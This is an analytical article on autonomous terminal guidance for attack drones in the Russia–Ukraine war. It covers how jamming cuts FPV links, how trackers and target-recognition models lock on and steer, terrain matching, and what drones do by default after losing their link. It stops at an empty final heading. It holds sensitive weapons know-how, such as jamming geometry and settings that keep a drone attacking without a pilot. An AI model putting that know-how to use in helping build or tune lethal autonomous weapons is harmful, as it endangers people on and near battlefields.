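# Autonomous terminal guidance against jamming in the Russia–Ukraine drone war

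## What does jamming do to an attack drone flown by radio?

Autonomous terminal guidance is software that steers an attack drone over the last stretch of its flight, after a person has picked the target. It works even if that person loses radio contact with the drone. Ukraine and Russia have both fielded it since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Both armies launch enormous numbers of small drones and try to stop the other's with electronic warfare (EW), the military use of radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's signals. The usual method is jamming, in which a transmitter broadcasts so much noise that a receiver cannot use its radio link or satellite-navigation signal. Terminal guidance is one way to counter jamming. Most published figures about it come from manufacturers, officials or one of the two armies, all of whom have reasons to distort them.

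### An attack from launch to impact

Most attack drones flown by radio are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which are small and cheap and have a camera that the pilot sees through. Jajcay (2025), who spent six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team, describes the standard model in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. It has four propellers, measures seven to twelve inches along each side and carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Each drone is used once, and a sortie costs about $500 in materiel.

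A commander requests an attack, often on a target that a reconnaissance drone is already watching. The crew first needs a free radio frequency, and getting one can take half an hour in a busy sector. After launch, the pilot wears video goggles and relies on knowledge of the local terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually sees both the FPV's video and the reconnaissance feed. The pilot may be up to 10 kilometres from the target. On arrival, the pilot must find the target in the video, line up and fly into it, correcting all the way, because an FPV cannot really hover or linger. In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact.

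An attack drone flown by radio depends on two radio links. Commands go up from the pilot's controller to a receiver on the drone, and video comes down on a separate channel, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains. A jammer has to overpower the signal at the receiver, so the command link is vulnerable at the drone, near the target, and the video link is vulnerable on the ground, where the pilot is.

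### How each link fails

A jammer cuts the command link by transmitting on the pilot's frequency, with a signal that is stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. The drone then crashes or, if it has a return function, flies back. The pilot's screen shows the warning "RXLOSS", for loss of the received signal. A pilot who can read that warning still has video and can watch the drone fall but cannot steer it. The loss may also be brief. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV, in which the warning appears several times early in the flight.

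The crudest way to jam a drone is to overpower its radio signal with a stronger one. A Ukrainian electronic warfare officer with the call sign "Secret", interviewed in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), compared this to drowning out a song with a bigger loudspeaker. A subtler method is like playing a second rapper at the same speed as the first, so that the listener cannot pick out the words. His unit has also used spoofing, sending false signals that the drone accepts as genuine. For a time, the unit could order Russian drones to reconnect to their operators; the drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and dropped.

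Video is harder to jam from the target, since a small jammer on a truck is kilometres away from the pilot's goggles, which receive the signal. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that Russian video jammers scan wide frequency ranges from high ground well behind the front and fill the pilot's picture with static, which crews call "snow". The Ukrainian technicians Schwennesen's team visited in January 2026 had command links that resisted Russian jamming remarkably well, but video was the weak point for both sides. Most frontline FPVs still send analogue video, whose wide, strong signal is easy to find and overpower. Digital video resists jamming better but costs more and adds delay, and the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 can decide an attack.

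Jamming satellite navigation harms FPVs much less than it harms larger drones that fly by coordinates. FPV crews assume they will have no satellite signal near the front, and short-range models often carry no satellite receiver at all. Without a compass or any other navigation aid, though, a pilot who loses the video picture also loses track of where the drone is.

Even without jamming, a drone often loses its radio link as it descends, because it drops below the radio horizon, the limit beyond which terrain or the Earth's curve blocks the signal. Over perfectly flat ground, the range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the pilot's antenna two metres up, a drone 10 kilometres away keeps its link until it is about a metre off the ground, but one 20 kilometres away loses it at about 12 metres. A hill or a tall building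 between pilot and target cuts the link at a much greater height. Jajcay's team sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and let inertia carry it in after the link was lost, but this was considerably less precise against a doorway or a basement entrance.

By Jajcay's tally, enemy EW brought down 31% of the team's sorties. About 3% more failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3% because of interference from other drones. These figures come from one team in one active sector, and they probably understate the effect of jamming because they leave out missions the team refused, knowing its drones could not get through.

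### The last few hundred metres

Russian electronic warfare units use both long-range and portable jammers, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. The long-range jammers are powerful enough to disrupt large areas. The portable ones cover a zone of roughly 200 to 300 metres around something valuable and disrupt drones on their final approach.

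Such a small bubble is enough because radio power falls with the square of distance. Suppose that a pilot and a jammer mounted on the target are 10 kilometres apart and transmit with equal power and similar antennas. Halfway between them, the drone receives both signals equally. One kilometre from the target, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the commands, and at 200 metres it is about 2,400 times as strong. A better transmitter or antenna moves the point at which control fails, but the ratio rises so steeply near the target that few pilots can overpower a jammer mounted on it. The drone is also descending as it approaches, so terrain weakens the pilot's signal while the jammer's grows stronger.

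The drone also needs its pilot most during this part of the flight. At 60 km/h, it takes 12 to 18 seconds to cross 200 to 300 metres. A truck doing 40 km/h travels 130 to 200 metres in that time, so a drone that only holds its last course will miss it. A parked vehicle is easier to hit, though wind or a poor angle can still make the attack fail.

### How jammers spread along the front

Early in the war, many drone crews faced almost no jamming. Ihor Shutyi, who commands an electronic warfare (EW) company in Ukraine's 56th Motorized Infantry Brigade, recalls in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* that his unit met almost no EW near Donetsk in late 2022. One of its Mavics, a Chinese commercial quadcopter, survived for six months. After the unit moved to Huliaipole in January 2023, it lost three Mavics in two weeks.

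Shutyi's brigade first received its own jammers around September 2023, but infantry commanders considered them a burden and passed them to the reconnaissance platoons. They changed their minds in December, when Russian FPVs struck one position 11 times in a day. Early in 2024, drivers with jammers on their pickups reported seeing drones drop in front of them. That autumn, *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, described jammers as common in trenches and on regular vehicles, although armies had once reserved them for their most valuable equipment.

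Drone makers moved to other frequencies. In 2023 FPVs worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz, but within two years they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews. Each new band required another jammer module. Shutyi's vehicles needed one module at the start of 2024, four or five by summer and seven by autumn, which was more than a pickup's generator could power. Infantry could barely carry the equivalent equipment. A unit can't simply jam every frequency, because a broadband jammer spreads its power thinly and also brings down friendly drones.

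By June 2026 Shutyi was calling trench electronic warfare definitively dead, in an account that appears in English as Dragoman's *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out*. He says it is hard enough to get soldiers in and out of the trenches, let alone jammers and fresh batteries. Large systems have moved back as the "kill zone", the belt in which drones hunt vehicles and soldiers, has widened. Vehicles still carry jammers, but their crews trust steel cages more. Russia still sends radio-controlled FPVs in bulk, some of them on old frequencies, because it lacks enough cable kits and newer radios to replace them.

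Shutyi's verdict does not hold for the whole front. In late 2026, Secret's teams were still working inside the kill zone near Pokrovsk, Kupiansk and elsewhere, some with heavy EW gear on their backs. The state of Russian jamming is harder to judge, because the evidence comes largely from Russia's opponents. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) called jamming ubiquitous on the front lines in November 2025. The Ukrainian specialists in LB.ua's *Вічні перегони. Як розвивається український РЕБ під час війни* (2026) said the following July that Russian EW had weakened, especially against the satellite internet service Starlink. Jamming in 2026 is probably patchy, thin over some forward trenches but still a serious obstacle around vehicles and equipment protected by jammers. The EW analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage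 is temporary.

### Four ways around the jammer

Drone makers can move to bands that the enemy does not yet jam, or use radios that hop between frequencies in flight, such as the 160-gram model from the Ukrainian firm Rise Technologies described in *160 grams, 118-km link, and jam-resistance by frequency-hopping* (Mukhina, 2026). Crews can fly a relay drone that hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and passes signals on. They can also replace radio with a thin glass cable that unwinds behind the drone. These fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Alternatively, onboard software can fly the drone the rest of the way once the pilot has marked a target in the camera picture.

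These countermeasures address different problems. Changing frequency does not help when a hill blocks the signal. A relay can carry the signal over the hill, but a jammer on the target can still interfere with it. Cable and onboard guidance overcome both obstacles, but only onboard guidance lets the drone continue without its pilot.

### Navigating, following and choosing

Manufacturers, soldiers and journalists call many of these drones "autonomous", a word that covers at least three different jobs. For example, UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* uses it for some Shaheds, which are long-range Russian attack drones of Iranian design. In it, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare over Kyiv blocks Shaheds that rely on GPS or radio, while autonomous ones still strike the city. "Autonomous" here means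 that the drone can fly without either signal. It doesn't specify whether the drone flies to a place that somebody chose beforehand or picks something out when it arrives.

Navigating means working out where the drone is and getting it to the right area. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone does this by eye. Some Ukrainian long-range drones follow a route that people have planned and, as CSIS describes, navigate by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data.

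Terminal guidance follows one object that a person has chosen and steers the drone into it. It starts at lock-on, when the software begins to track that object in the image. The Ukrainian military calls this "last-mile navigation", a potentially misleading term that, according to CSIS, refers to the final approach after the operator has confirmed the target.

Target selection is the decision about which object or person to strike. Software can help with it and still leave the decision to a person. For example, automatic target recognition finds and classifies objects in an image, but a pilot may decide not to attack a truck it has outlined. Under the US Defense Department directive that CSIS cites, a weapon is fully autonomous when it can select and attack targets after activation with no further human intervention. CSIS found in 2025 that the systems in Ukraine typically did not carry out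 that whole process by themselves. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes a similar situation in June 2026. People still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight.

Guidance software that follows a target can also help choose it. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his system can now recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he marks an approximate spot from two or three kilometres away, he said, the system moves the mark onto the car.

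## How can a drone finish its attack without the operator?

The pilot flies an FPV drone with terminal guidance like any other for most of its mission. Once a target is in view, the pilot marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then finds the marked object in each new camera frame and adjusts the flight to reach it. This tracking and steering doesn't need a radio link, because the camera, computer and motors are all on the drone.

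### From the pilot's mark to impact

CSIS describes how an attack works with VGI-9, which manufacturers called one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems. The crew unlocks the targeting function with a PIN before each mission, so that the function is useless to anyone who captures the drone. In flight, the pilot sees the live video, an enlarged view in one corner and readings that show how badly jamming is affecting the link. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot switches on the lock, and the drone starts its final descent towards the chosen point. The software finishes the approach if the link fails, but while the link works, the pilot can still nudge the drone sideways, for example towards a tank's thinner armour.

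The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a similar module, showed CSIS how the handover looks on screen. The pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flipped one switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck across the image while another flew the drone. A separate neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched the company's team practise on an old Lada. A green marker turned red, and the drone took over and dived. Because nobody was jamming his link, the operator could take back control just before impact and save the car for the next test.

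The pilot needs both radio links until lock-on, after which the drone can continue its attack without them. Euromaidan Press describes a Russian-intercepted video in which an FPV drone keeps its lock and flies on after the signal is lost.

Onboard guidance also removes the delay between a change in the camera's view and the pilot's correction. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among pilots' difficulties, far longer than the lag of a video link that is working normally. A truck travelling at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres in that time.

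### Following a patch of the image

The simplest software for this job is a tracker. At lock-on, it stores a small patch of the image around the pilot's mark. In the next frame, a fraction of a second later, it searches near the old position for the area that most resembles the stored patch. It records the new position and repeats the search with each frame. The search takes little computing power because an object cannot move far between frames. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the tracker to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years.

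A tracker has no information about what the patch shows. It will follow a haystack or a shadow as readily as a tank, so identifying the target is entirely the pilot's job. This also means a pilot can lock on to a soldier, a bunker or a missile launcher without anyone first training the software to recognize it.

The target is hard to track because its appearance changes during the approach. It looks larger as the drone gets closer, and a truck that turns a corner shows its side instead of its back. A tracker therefore has to keep updating its stored image patch. If it updates too slowly, the turning truck stops resembling the patch and the lock breaks. If it updates too quickly, the patch picks up bits of road and grass, and the lock can slide onto the ground beside the truck.

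When a target disappears behind trees, the software has nothing to match. It can assume the target is still moving as before and look for it further along that path. This works for a gap of about a second on a straight road, but if the driver brakes under the trees, the software will search in the wrong place. It will then lose the lock if it accepts only very close matches, and may lock onto something similar if it accepts looser ones.

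A guidance system can also lose a target that blends into the background, even when nothing blocks the view. The American Maverick missile, in service since 1972, homed on a spot that was brighter or darker than its surroundings. In early testing, one broke away from a tank and landed in a bush.

### Recognising a kind of object

Automatic target recognition relies on stored knowledge of what certain objects look like. Developers train a neural network on many images in which people have outlined and labelled objects such as tanks and trucks. Training adjusts the network until its labels agree with theirs. In flight, according to CSIS, the software detects something of interest, classifies it, for example as a vehicle or a person, and then tracks it.

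Each label comes with a score. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, demonstrated this on his computer for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A percentage appeared above each Russian combat vehicle, low for those in the distance and up to 90% for some in the foreground. Hipp said his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is hard to interpret because a network's score measures how well an image fits a learned pattern, and the wrong object can score high. A demonstration on chosen images does not show how often that happens in combat.

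The software's developers decide which categories of object it can tell apart. ZIR, another Ukrainian module that CSIS examined, has categories for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. "Civilian car" refers to the vehicle's shape, and the people inside may be soldiers or a family. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that such software can tell a tank from a human but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or even a soldier from a civilian. Ukraine's defence ministry has since claimed that newer drones can do more, including detect decoys.

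Recognition can sometimes help a tracker keep a target it would otherwise lose. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one of the biggest changes in his software was the ability to recognise a target as it passes through shadows or treelines. Older software locked on to a set of pixels, which a shadow can change completely. The system that the pilot Mex described to Reuters also uses recognition, to move a rough mark onto the nearby car.

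Software that can recognise a type of object cannot necessarily recognise one particular object. If two similar trucks pass behind the same trees, the software can identify both as trucks when they come out, but it may have only their position and movement to indicate which one the pilot marked. A lock recovered this way may be more likely to end up on a vehicle, but with less certainty that it is the intended one.

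### Steering to a collision course

After a drone locates the target in its camera image, it still needs a rule for where to fly. Heading straight for the target works well against a parked truck in still air. But if the truck is crossing the drone's path and the drone keeps heading straight for it, the drone is always aiming at a place the truck is about to leave, so it flies in a curve and ends up chasing the truck from behind.

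Sailors have an old rule for avoiding collisions. If another ship stays in the same direction from yours while it gets closer, the two will collide. A guided weapon can use the same rule to hit its target. When the line from the weapon to the target swings right, the weapon turns right, and the faster the line swings, the harder it turns. Once the line stops swinging, the weapon is heading for the point where the target will be. Engineers call this proportional navigation, and homing missiles have used it for decades.

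Suppose a drone flies at 60 km/h and a truck 300 metres away crosses in front of it at 40 km/h. If the drone always flies straight at the truck, it needs about 32 seconds to catch it. On a collision course, it flies about 42 degrees ahead of the truck and arrives in 24 seconds. A quadcopter can do this without losing sight of the truck, because it can face one way while travelling another.

The method works without predicting where the truck will go. If the truck brakes or turns, the line between the drone and the truck starts to swing again, and the drone corrects its course. It corrects in the same way when a gust of wind pushes it sideways. But the method depends on the tracker continuously supplying accurate positions. If the lock slips from the truck to a bush, the drone will steer into the bush.

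Ukrainian companies encrypt their guidance software to stop Russia from copying it, so outsiders can seldom tell which steering rule a module uses. Some modules may simply steer the drone at the target. CSIS expected only future versions of the software to anticipate a vehicle's manoeuvres. The study gives maximum target speeds of 64 km/h for ZIR and 80 km/h for VGI-9, and a precision of roughly 90 centimetres for ZIR. It also found that operators expected a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning somewhere on a tank or trench but not necessarily at its weakest point.

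A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said the drones had problems homing on moving targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances, but quadcopters often struggled even to get within range of a target. The top speeds therefore probably reflect what a system can manage in good conditions.

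### How far away a lock can start

According to CSIS, advances in recognition extended drones' lock-on range from 300 metres to an average of about 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 60 km/h, a drone covers 1 kilometre in a minute.

The increase matters because a pilot who can lock on only at 300 metres has to do it at the edge of a portable jammer's zone, perhaps with the picture already breaking up. At 1 kilometre, the pilot has about 40 seconds before the drone reaches the jamming. A powerful jammer on a vehicle may cut the link further out, so even 1 kilometre may be too late. An early lock also helps where terrain blocks the signal, since the pilot can mark the target while the drone is still high enough to stay connected.

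Other sources give shorter distances. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar said that the software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

Differences between cameras could explain much of the gap. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels in size. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree wide-angle lens and produces a picture 720 pixels wide. At 1 kilometre, each pixel covers almost 3 metres, so a tank seen from the side is two or three pixels long. At 300 metres, it is about eight. A 30-degree lens would show the tank about nine pixels long at 1 kilometre,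 but a pilot would find it much harder to fly with such a narrow view.

The distances in the CSIS study also come partly from companies that sell these systems, and the study does not separate the range at which software can recognise a tank from the range at which it can follow a target that a pilot has marked. One kilometre is plausible for a large vehicle seen through a good camera in clear air. The usable distance is probably much shorter if the target is a person or the drone has a cheap analogue camera.

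### Small models on cheap chips

A jammed drone cannot rely on a remote data centre to process its video. It has to process about 30 frames per second on a board that an FPV can carry and that is cheap enough to lose in each attack. The Fourth Law's module, which consists of a camera and a small computer, costs about $50 to $100, according to CSIS. This adds 10 to 20% to the cost of a sortie that would otherwise cost about $500.

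More computing power adds weight and drains the battery. As Euromaidan Press explains, that reduces the explosives or sensors a drone can carry, or how far it can fly. Slow processing is also a problem, because a drone that steers by an old video frame aims at where the target used to be.

Developers therefore make the model smaller. A neural network consists largely of numbers set during training, and the computer must calculate with them for every frame. A network that only has to recognise eight kinds of object, seen from low altitude through one type of camera, needs far fewer numbers than one meant to recognise anything anywhere. It also needs fewer example images, and developers can retrain it quickly when conditions change. They often start with free, publicly available models and retrain them on footage from the war.

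The training images have to closely match what the drone's camera will see. Bondar told Breaking Defense that developers often tailor their data to one sector of the front and one type of drone, since a tank looks very different from a high-flying reconnaissance drone than from an FPV flying low over fields. Even the camera model matters. Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a large collection of labelled battlefield images, and approved companies can select the ones that suit their drone. The companies train their models on government computers and take away only the finished software.

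A narrow model is less reliable outside the conditions it was trained on. A network trained mostly on summer footage can make mistakes when there is snow or when a vehicle has been repainted. CSIS reports that the ministry's team looks for such weaknesses by testing models on separate images, which include tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Retraining can fix a known weakness, but only after someone has collected and labelled new footage. The quality of that footage also limits retraining, because much of it comes from cheap analogue cameras.

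CSIS says recognition software detects targets faster and more accurately than people can. But an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces gave Euromaidan Press a less favourable account. When crews tried out drones with AI on the battlefield, he said, the software often missed things that a pilot with good eyesight could pick out, even though developers had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. His account deserves more weight because it concerns results at the front and he had no product to sell. The software's weakness at detection matters less when a pilot has already found the target, since a small model can be good enough to keep tracking a truck even if it is poor at finding one.

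### Finding the way without satellites

Before they can attack, drones that fly far behind the front face the problem of reaching the right area. According to *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026), Russian electronic warfare can disrupt satellite navigation more than 50 kilometres behind the front line. Drones bound for Russia itself also have to cross a strip of electronic warfare systems along the border, which CSIS describes as 60 kilometres wide.

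Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its speed, heading and time since launch, but the errors add up. If the speed estimate is 2% off, the drone will be 4 kilometres from its calculated position after 200 kilometres. Some drones measure their movement more directly by tracking features on the ground with a camera. This method, visual odometry, needs enough visible detail, and it also builds up small errors over a long flight. According to CSIS, the American company Skydio could at first use its version only below 30 metres, and later extended it to 300.

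Terrain matching corrects the drone's accumulated position error. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route. In flight, a downward-facing camera photographs the ground, and the computer uses roads, rivers and the shape of the land to find the best match in the stored images. A good match gives the drone's actual position and resets the error to near zero. With a match every 10 kilometres, the same 2% error would never grow much beyond 200 metres. Isegoria's *The drone uses real-time views from a downward-facing optical camera* (2025) quotes a comparison with a traveller who checks landmarks against a map.

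Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes terrain-matching systems for Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that the matching network is "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well", including the flight controller and the air-pressure sensors. The camera also needs a clear view, and fresh snow or flooding can make the ground look different from the stored picture. Ukraine's defence ministry says in *Smart weapons* that the method works by day and by night.

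Terrain matching and terminal guidance cannot replace each other. A satellite image from last month will not show a truck that parked this morning, but a tracker can steer a drone into it without a map. Many FPVs have terminal guidance but no terrain matching, because a pilot flies them to the target area. The reverse combination also exists. CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone could fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator still flew most of its final approach by hand.

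Developers are now combining the two functions. On a training field in western Ukraine, the Kyiv Independent watched a reconnaissance drone photograph a parked car from every angle, along with the route to it. A cheap attack drone then used those images to navigate to the car on its own. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered and reached the car without help from the operators.

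In a June 2026 account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar combination in the drones it uses against Russian supply routes. An operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map. Onboard software then takes over, checks the drone's position against satellite images, and searches the video for military equipment. When it recognises a valid target, it places the tracking marker itself and steers the drone into a dive. The ministry also says a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. The account does not explain when the operator makes that decision, or how the decision reaches the drone if the link is already down.

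## What does the drone do by default once the link is lost?

Every drone flown by radio needs a setting for what to do when it loses its operator's signal. This lost-link default can end an attack or let it continue with nobody in control. It also determines how much time passes between the last human decision and the moment the drone hits something.

### Six possible defaults

The table lists the defaults by how much of the attack they leave to the drone's software, from none to almost all.

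| Default | What the drone does | A person's last decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Cuts its motors and drops | Steering, until the link fails. There is no attack. |
| Return | Flies back to where it took off | Choosing the launch point. There is no attack. |
| Hold its last course | Keeps flying as it was | The pilot's final correction, just before the link fails |
| Finish on a locked target | Tracks the marked object and steers into it | Marking the target, or letting the attack run while the link still works |
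| Fly on to a programmed point | Follows a stored route to a place | Choosing the place, usually before launch |
| Search for a new target | Looks for certain kinds of object and attacks one | Choosing the area and the kinds of object. Nobody chooses the particular object. |

Many hobby FPV drones are set by default to fall when they lose the link. Oscar Liang's hobbyist guide, *What’s Failsafe and How to Setup on FPV Drone*, describes this process in Betaflight, a free flight-control program. When the signal stops, the software cuts the throttle and centres the other controls. If the signal has not come back after 1.5 seconds, the motors switch off and the drone drops. The owner can instead set the drone to descend slowly or fly back to its launch point.

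A drone can hold its last course by design or by accident. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, a manual page for a free autopilot, warns that some cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions after they lose the signal, so the autopilot cannot detect the loss. A drone that was flying straight at a parked truck may still hit it, while one that was turning keeps turning.

From a distance, a drone holding its course looks the same as one locked onto a target, but only the locked drone reacts if the target moves. A drone sent to a programmed point flies there regardless of what is there when it arrives. Some attack drones carry no radio, so they can only fly to a programmed point or search for a target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports a case of a drone searching, in which Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition software in the wreckage.

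The biggest step in the table is from a programmed point to a search, because a person no longer chooses either the object or its exact location. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set a limit close to this step. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it was not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. An American drone built to that rule could finish its attack on a truck its operator had locked onto, but it could not look for another.

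### Why attack drones carry on

A civilian drone usually abandons its flight when it loses its link. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, in the manual for the free autopilot PX4, calls returning home a common response. The owner wants the drone back, the launch point is usually clear ground, and finishing the job isn't worth the risk of an uncontrolled drone hitting somebody. A drone needs to know its position to fly home, so ArduPilot, another free autopilot, lands it on the spot if satellite navigation isn't working. ArduPilot also lets owners choose to have the drone continue, which could suit a survey drone that passes behind a hill halfway along a planned route.

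The crew of an attack drone never expects it back. If the drone falls when it loses contact, the crew loses the drone, the time spent waiting for a free frequency, and often the target. A guidance module adds 10 to 20% to the cost of a sortie, so it pays for itself if it raises the number of hits by the same proportion, for example from 40 to between 44 and 48 per 100 sorties. However, it can help only the drones that lose contact after lock-on.

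Some targets may be out of reach without terminal guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), the pilot Mex recalls a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank. Without the extra guidance, he says, "we simply could not hit it".

An abort default would also let the enemy decide whether the attack goes ahead. If every drone broke off when it lost its signal, a jammer with a reach of 300 metres would protect any truck that carried it. The same jammer does little against a drone that has already locked on and continues its attack. It may even make things worse for people near the truck, because the pilot can no longer call the drone off. The defender therefore has a reason to cut the link before the pilot can lock on, and the attacker has a reason to lock on from further away.

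Bringing the drone home would endanger the crew and friendly infantry. It would fly back over the infantry with a live warhead and no pilot, and they would have seconds to identify it. Anyone following it would find the launch site. Many short-range FPVs could not return anyway, because they carry no satellite receiver and may not have enough battery. Landing where it lost contact would be safer for the crew, but the enemy could capture the drone and its software.

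A drone that falls when it loses its link is also dangerous, because its explosive lands somewhere nobody chose. If the pilot has properly identified the target and the drone is seconds away, continuing is often less dangerous, even for bystanders. The case for continuing weakens the longer the drone flies without a pilot.

Developers have to build in the ability to keep flying after the link is lost. Under Betaflight's standard settings, a drone would drop 1.5 seconds after losing its signal, or about 40 metres further on at 100 km/h, even if its tracker still had a perfect lock. To prevent this, either the guidance module must keep sending the flight controller commands in place of the pilot's, or the developers must change the setting. ArduPilot has an option that keeps a drone flying after radio loss if it is in "guided" mode, in which another computer can direct it.

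### Evidence that drones continue

One early video shows a Ukrainian FPV drone hitting a Russian tank. The Ukrainian activist Serhii Sternenko said the drone had flown through active jamming and completed the final stage of the attack by itself. He later posted a second video, of a strike on a parked car. The US defence news site The War Zone examined both in *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* and called the claims "a bit overblown". Neither target was moving, so an autopilot that held the drone's last course could have been enough to hit them. Another drone filmed the tank strike, but from too far away to show the attacking drone in detail. Sternenko was also raising money for more than 1,300 of the drones, which gave him a reason to promote the technology.

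Better evidence would show the drone losing its signal and then following a target as it turns. The Ukrainian video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted comes closer, because it includes the pilot's on-screen display. In Euromaidan Press's article, which relays an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, the "RXLOSS" warnings come early in the flight. At 56 seconds the drone is still waiting for the pilot to confirm a target, and at 1:02 the display changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". The article describes no loss of signal after that, though it presents the video as an attack that continued after the drone lost its signal.

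Even the early warnings may mark very short gaps in the signal. According to Betaflight's *GPS Rescue 4.5*, RXLOSS appears after a tenth of a second without one and stays on the screen for half a second. If the drone ran Betaflight, as the warning's wording suggests, it may have survived only a few brief interruptions before lock-on. The video is good evidence that the drone could attack without further input, but the pilot may still have been able to intervene.

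*Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, relays Ukrainian soldiers' account of a strike by a Khartiia Brigade drone unit on a vehicle about 20 kilometres from the launch point. The link was patchy, but the drone stayed locked on the vehicle and dived.

According to 24 Kanal's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), Dmytro Zhluktenko told Business Insider in August 2026 that many modern Ukrainian drones have a target lock and can finish an attack after Russian jamming cuts the video or command link. Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment and a former drone operator, stressed that the operator still chooses the target.

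Zhluktenko's example was the Hornet, an attack drone connected to its operator through Starlink. The connection can drop when the drone manoeuvres sharply or dives steeply, so a Hornet may finish its attack without its operator even where nobody is jamming it.

According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), this kind of guidance came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range FPVs and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that attack Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres from the front.

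Accounts from Ukrainian units make it very likely that some drones are regularly used with a default of continuing the mission once the link is lost. However, these accounts come from only one side of the war and don't give the share of attacks in which the operator had lost contact.

### The June 2025 airfield strikes

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian airfields with FPVs that it had brought close to them in trucks. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, the SBU claims hits on 41 aircraft and says that some drones lost their signal and "switched to a pre-planned route using AI", and that the warhead went off automatically on contact with a specific target.

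People had chosen those targets in advance. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said each operator was assigned a specific aircraft and had a terrain model showing the route and the buildings along it. If a drone lost its link and flew the rest of the way alone, the last human decision about its target could have come before launch.

It is unclear how much AI Operation Spider's Web involved. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the drones navigated with ArduPilot, which let them continue when their pilots temporarily lost the signal. An autopilot can follow a stored route without image recognition, and an ordinary contact fuse can set off a warhead automatically. But Chatham House also cites reports that the SBU had used museum aircraft to train software to hit the planes' weak spots.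 The defence intelligence company Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets.

A drone that lost its link could therefore have recognised its assigned bomber, or flown to a set of coordinates and hit whatever stood there. The SBU's statement fits both explanations. It also omits how many drones lost their signal and how many of those hit an aircraft.

Parked bombers are well suited to a programmed attack because they are large, often stay in the same place for hours, and are on a military base. A truck on a public road has none of these features, so it matters much more how long ago a human made the last decision.

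### How long nobody can call off the attack

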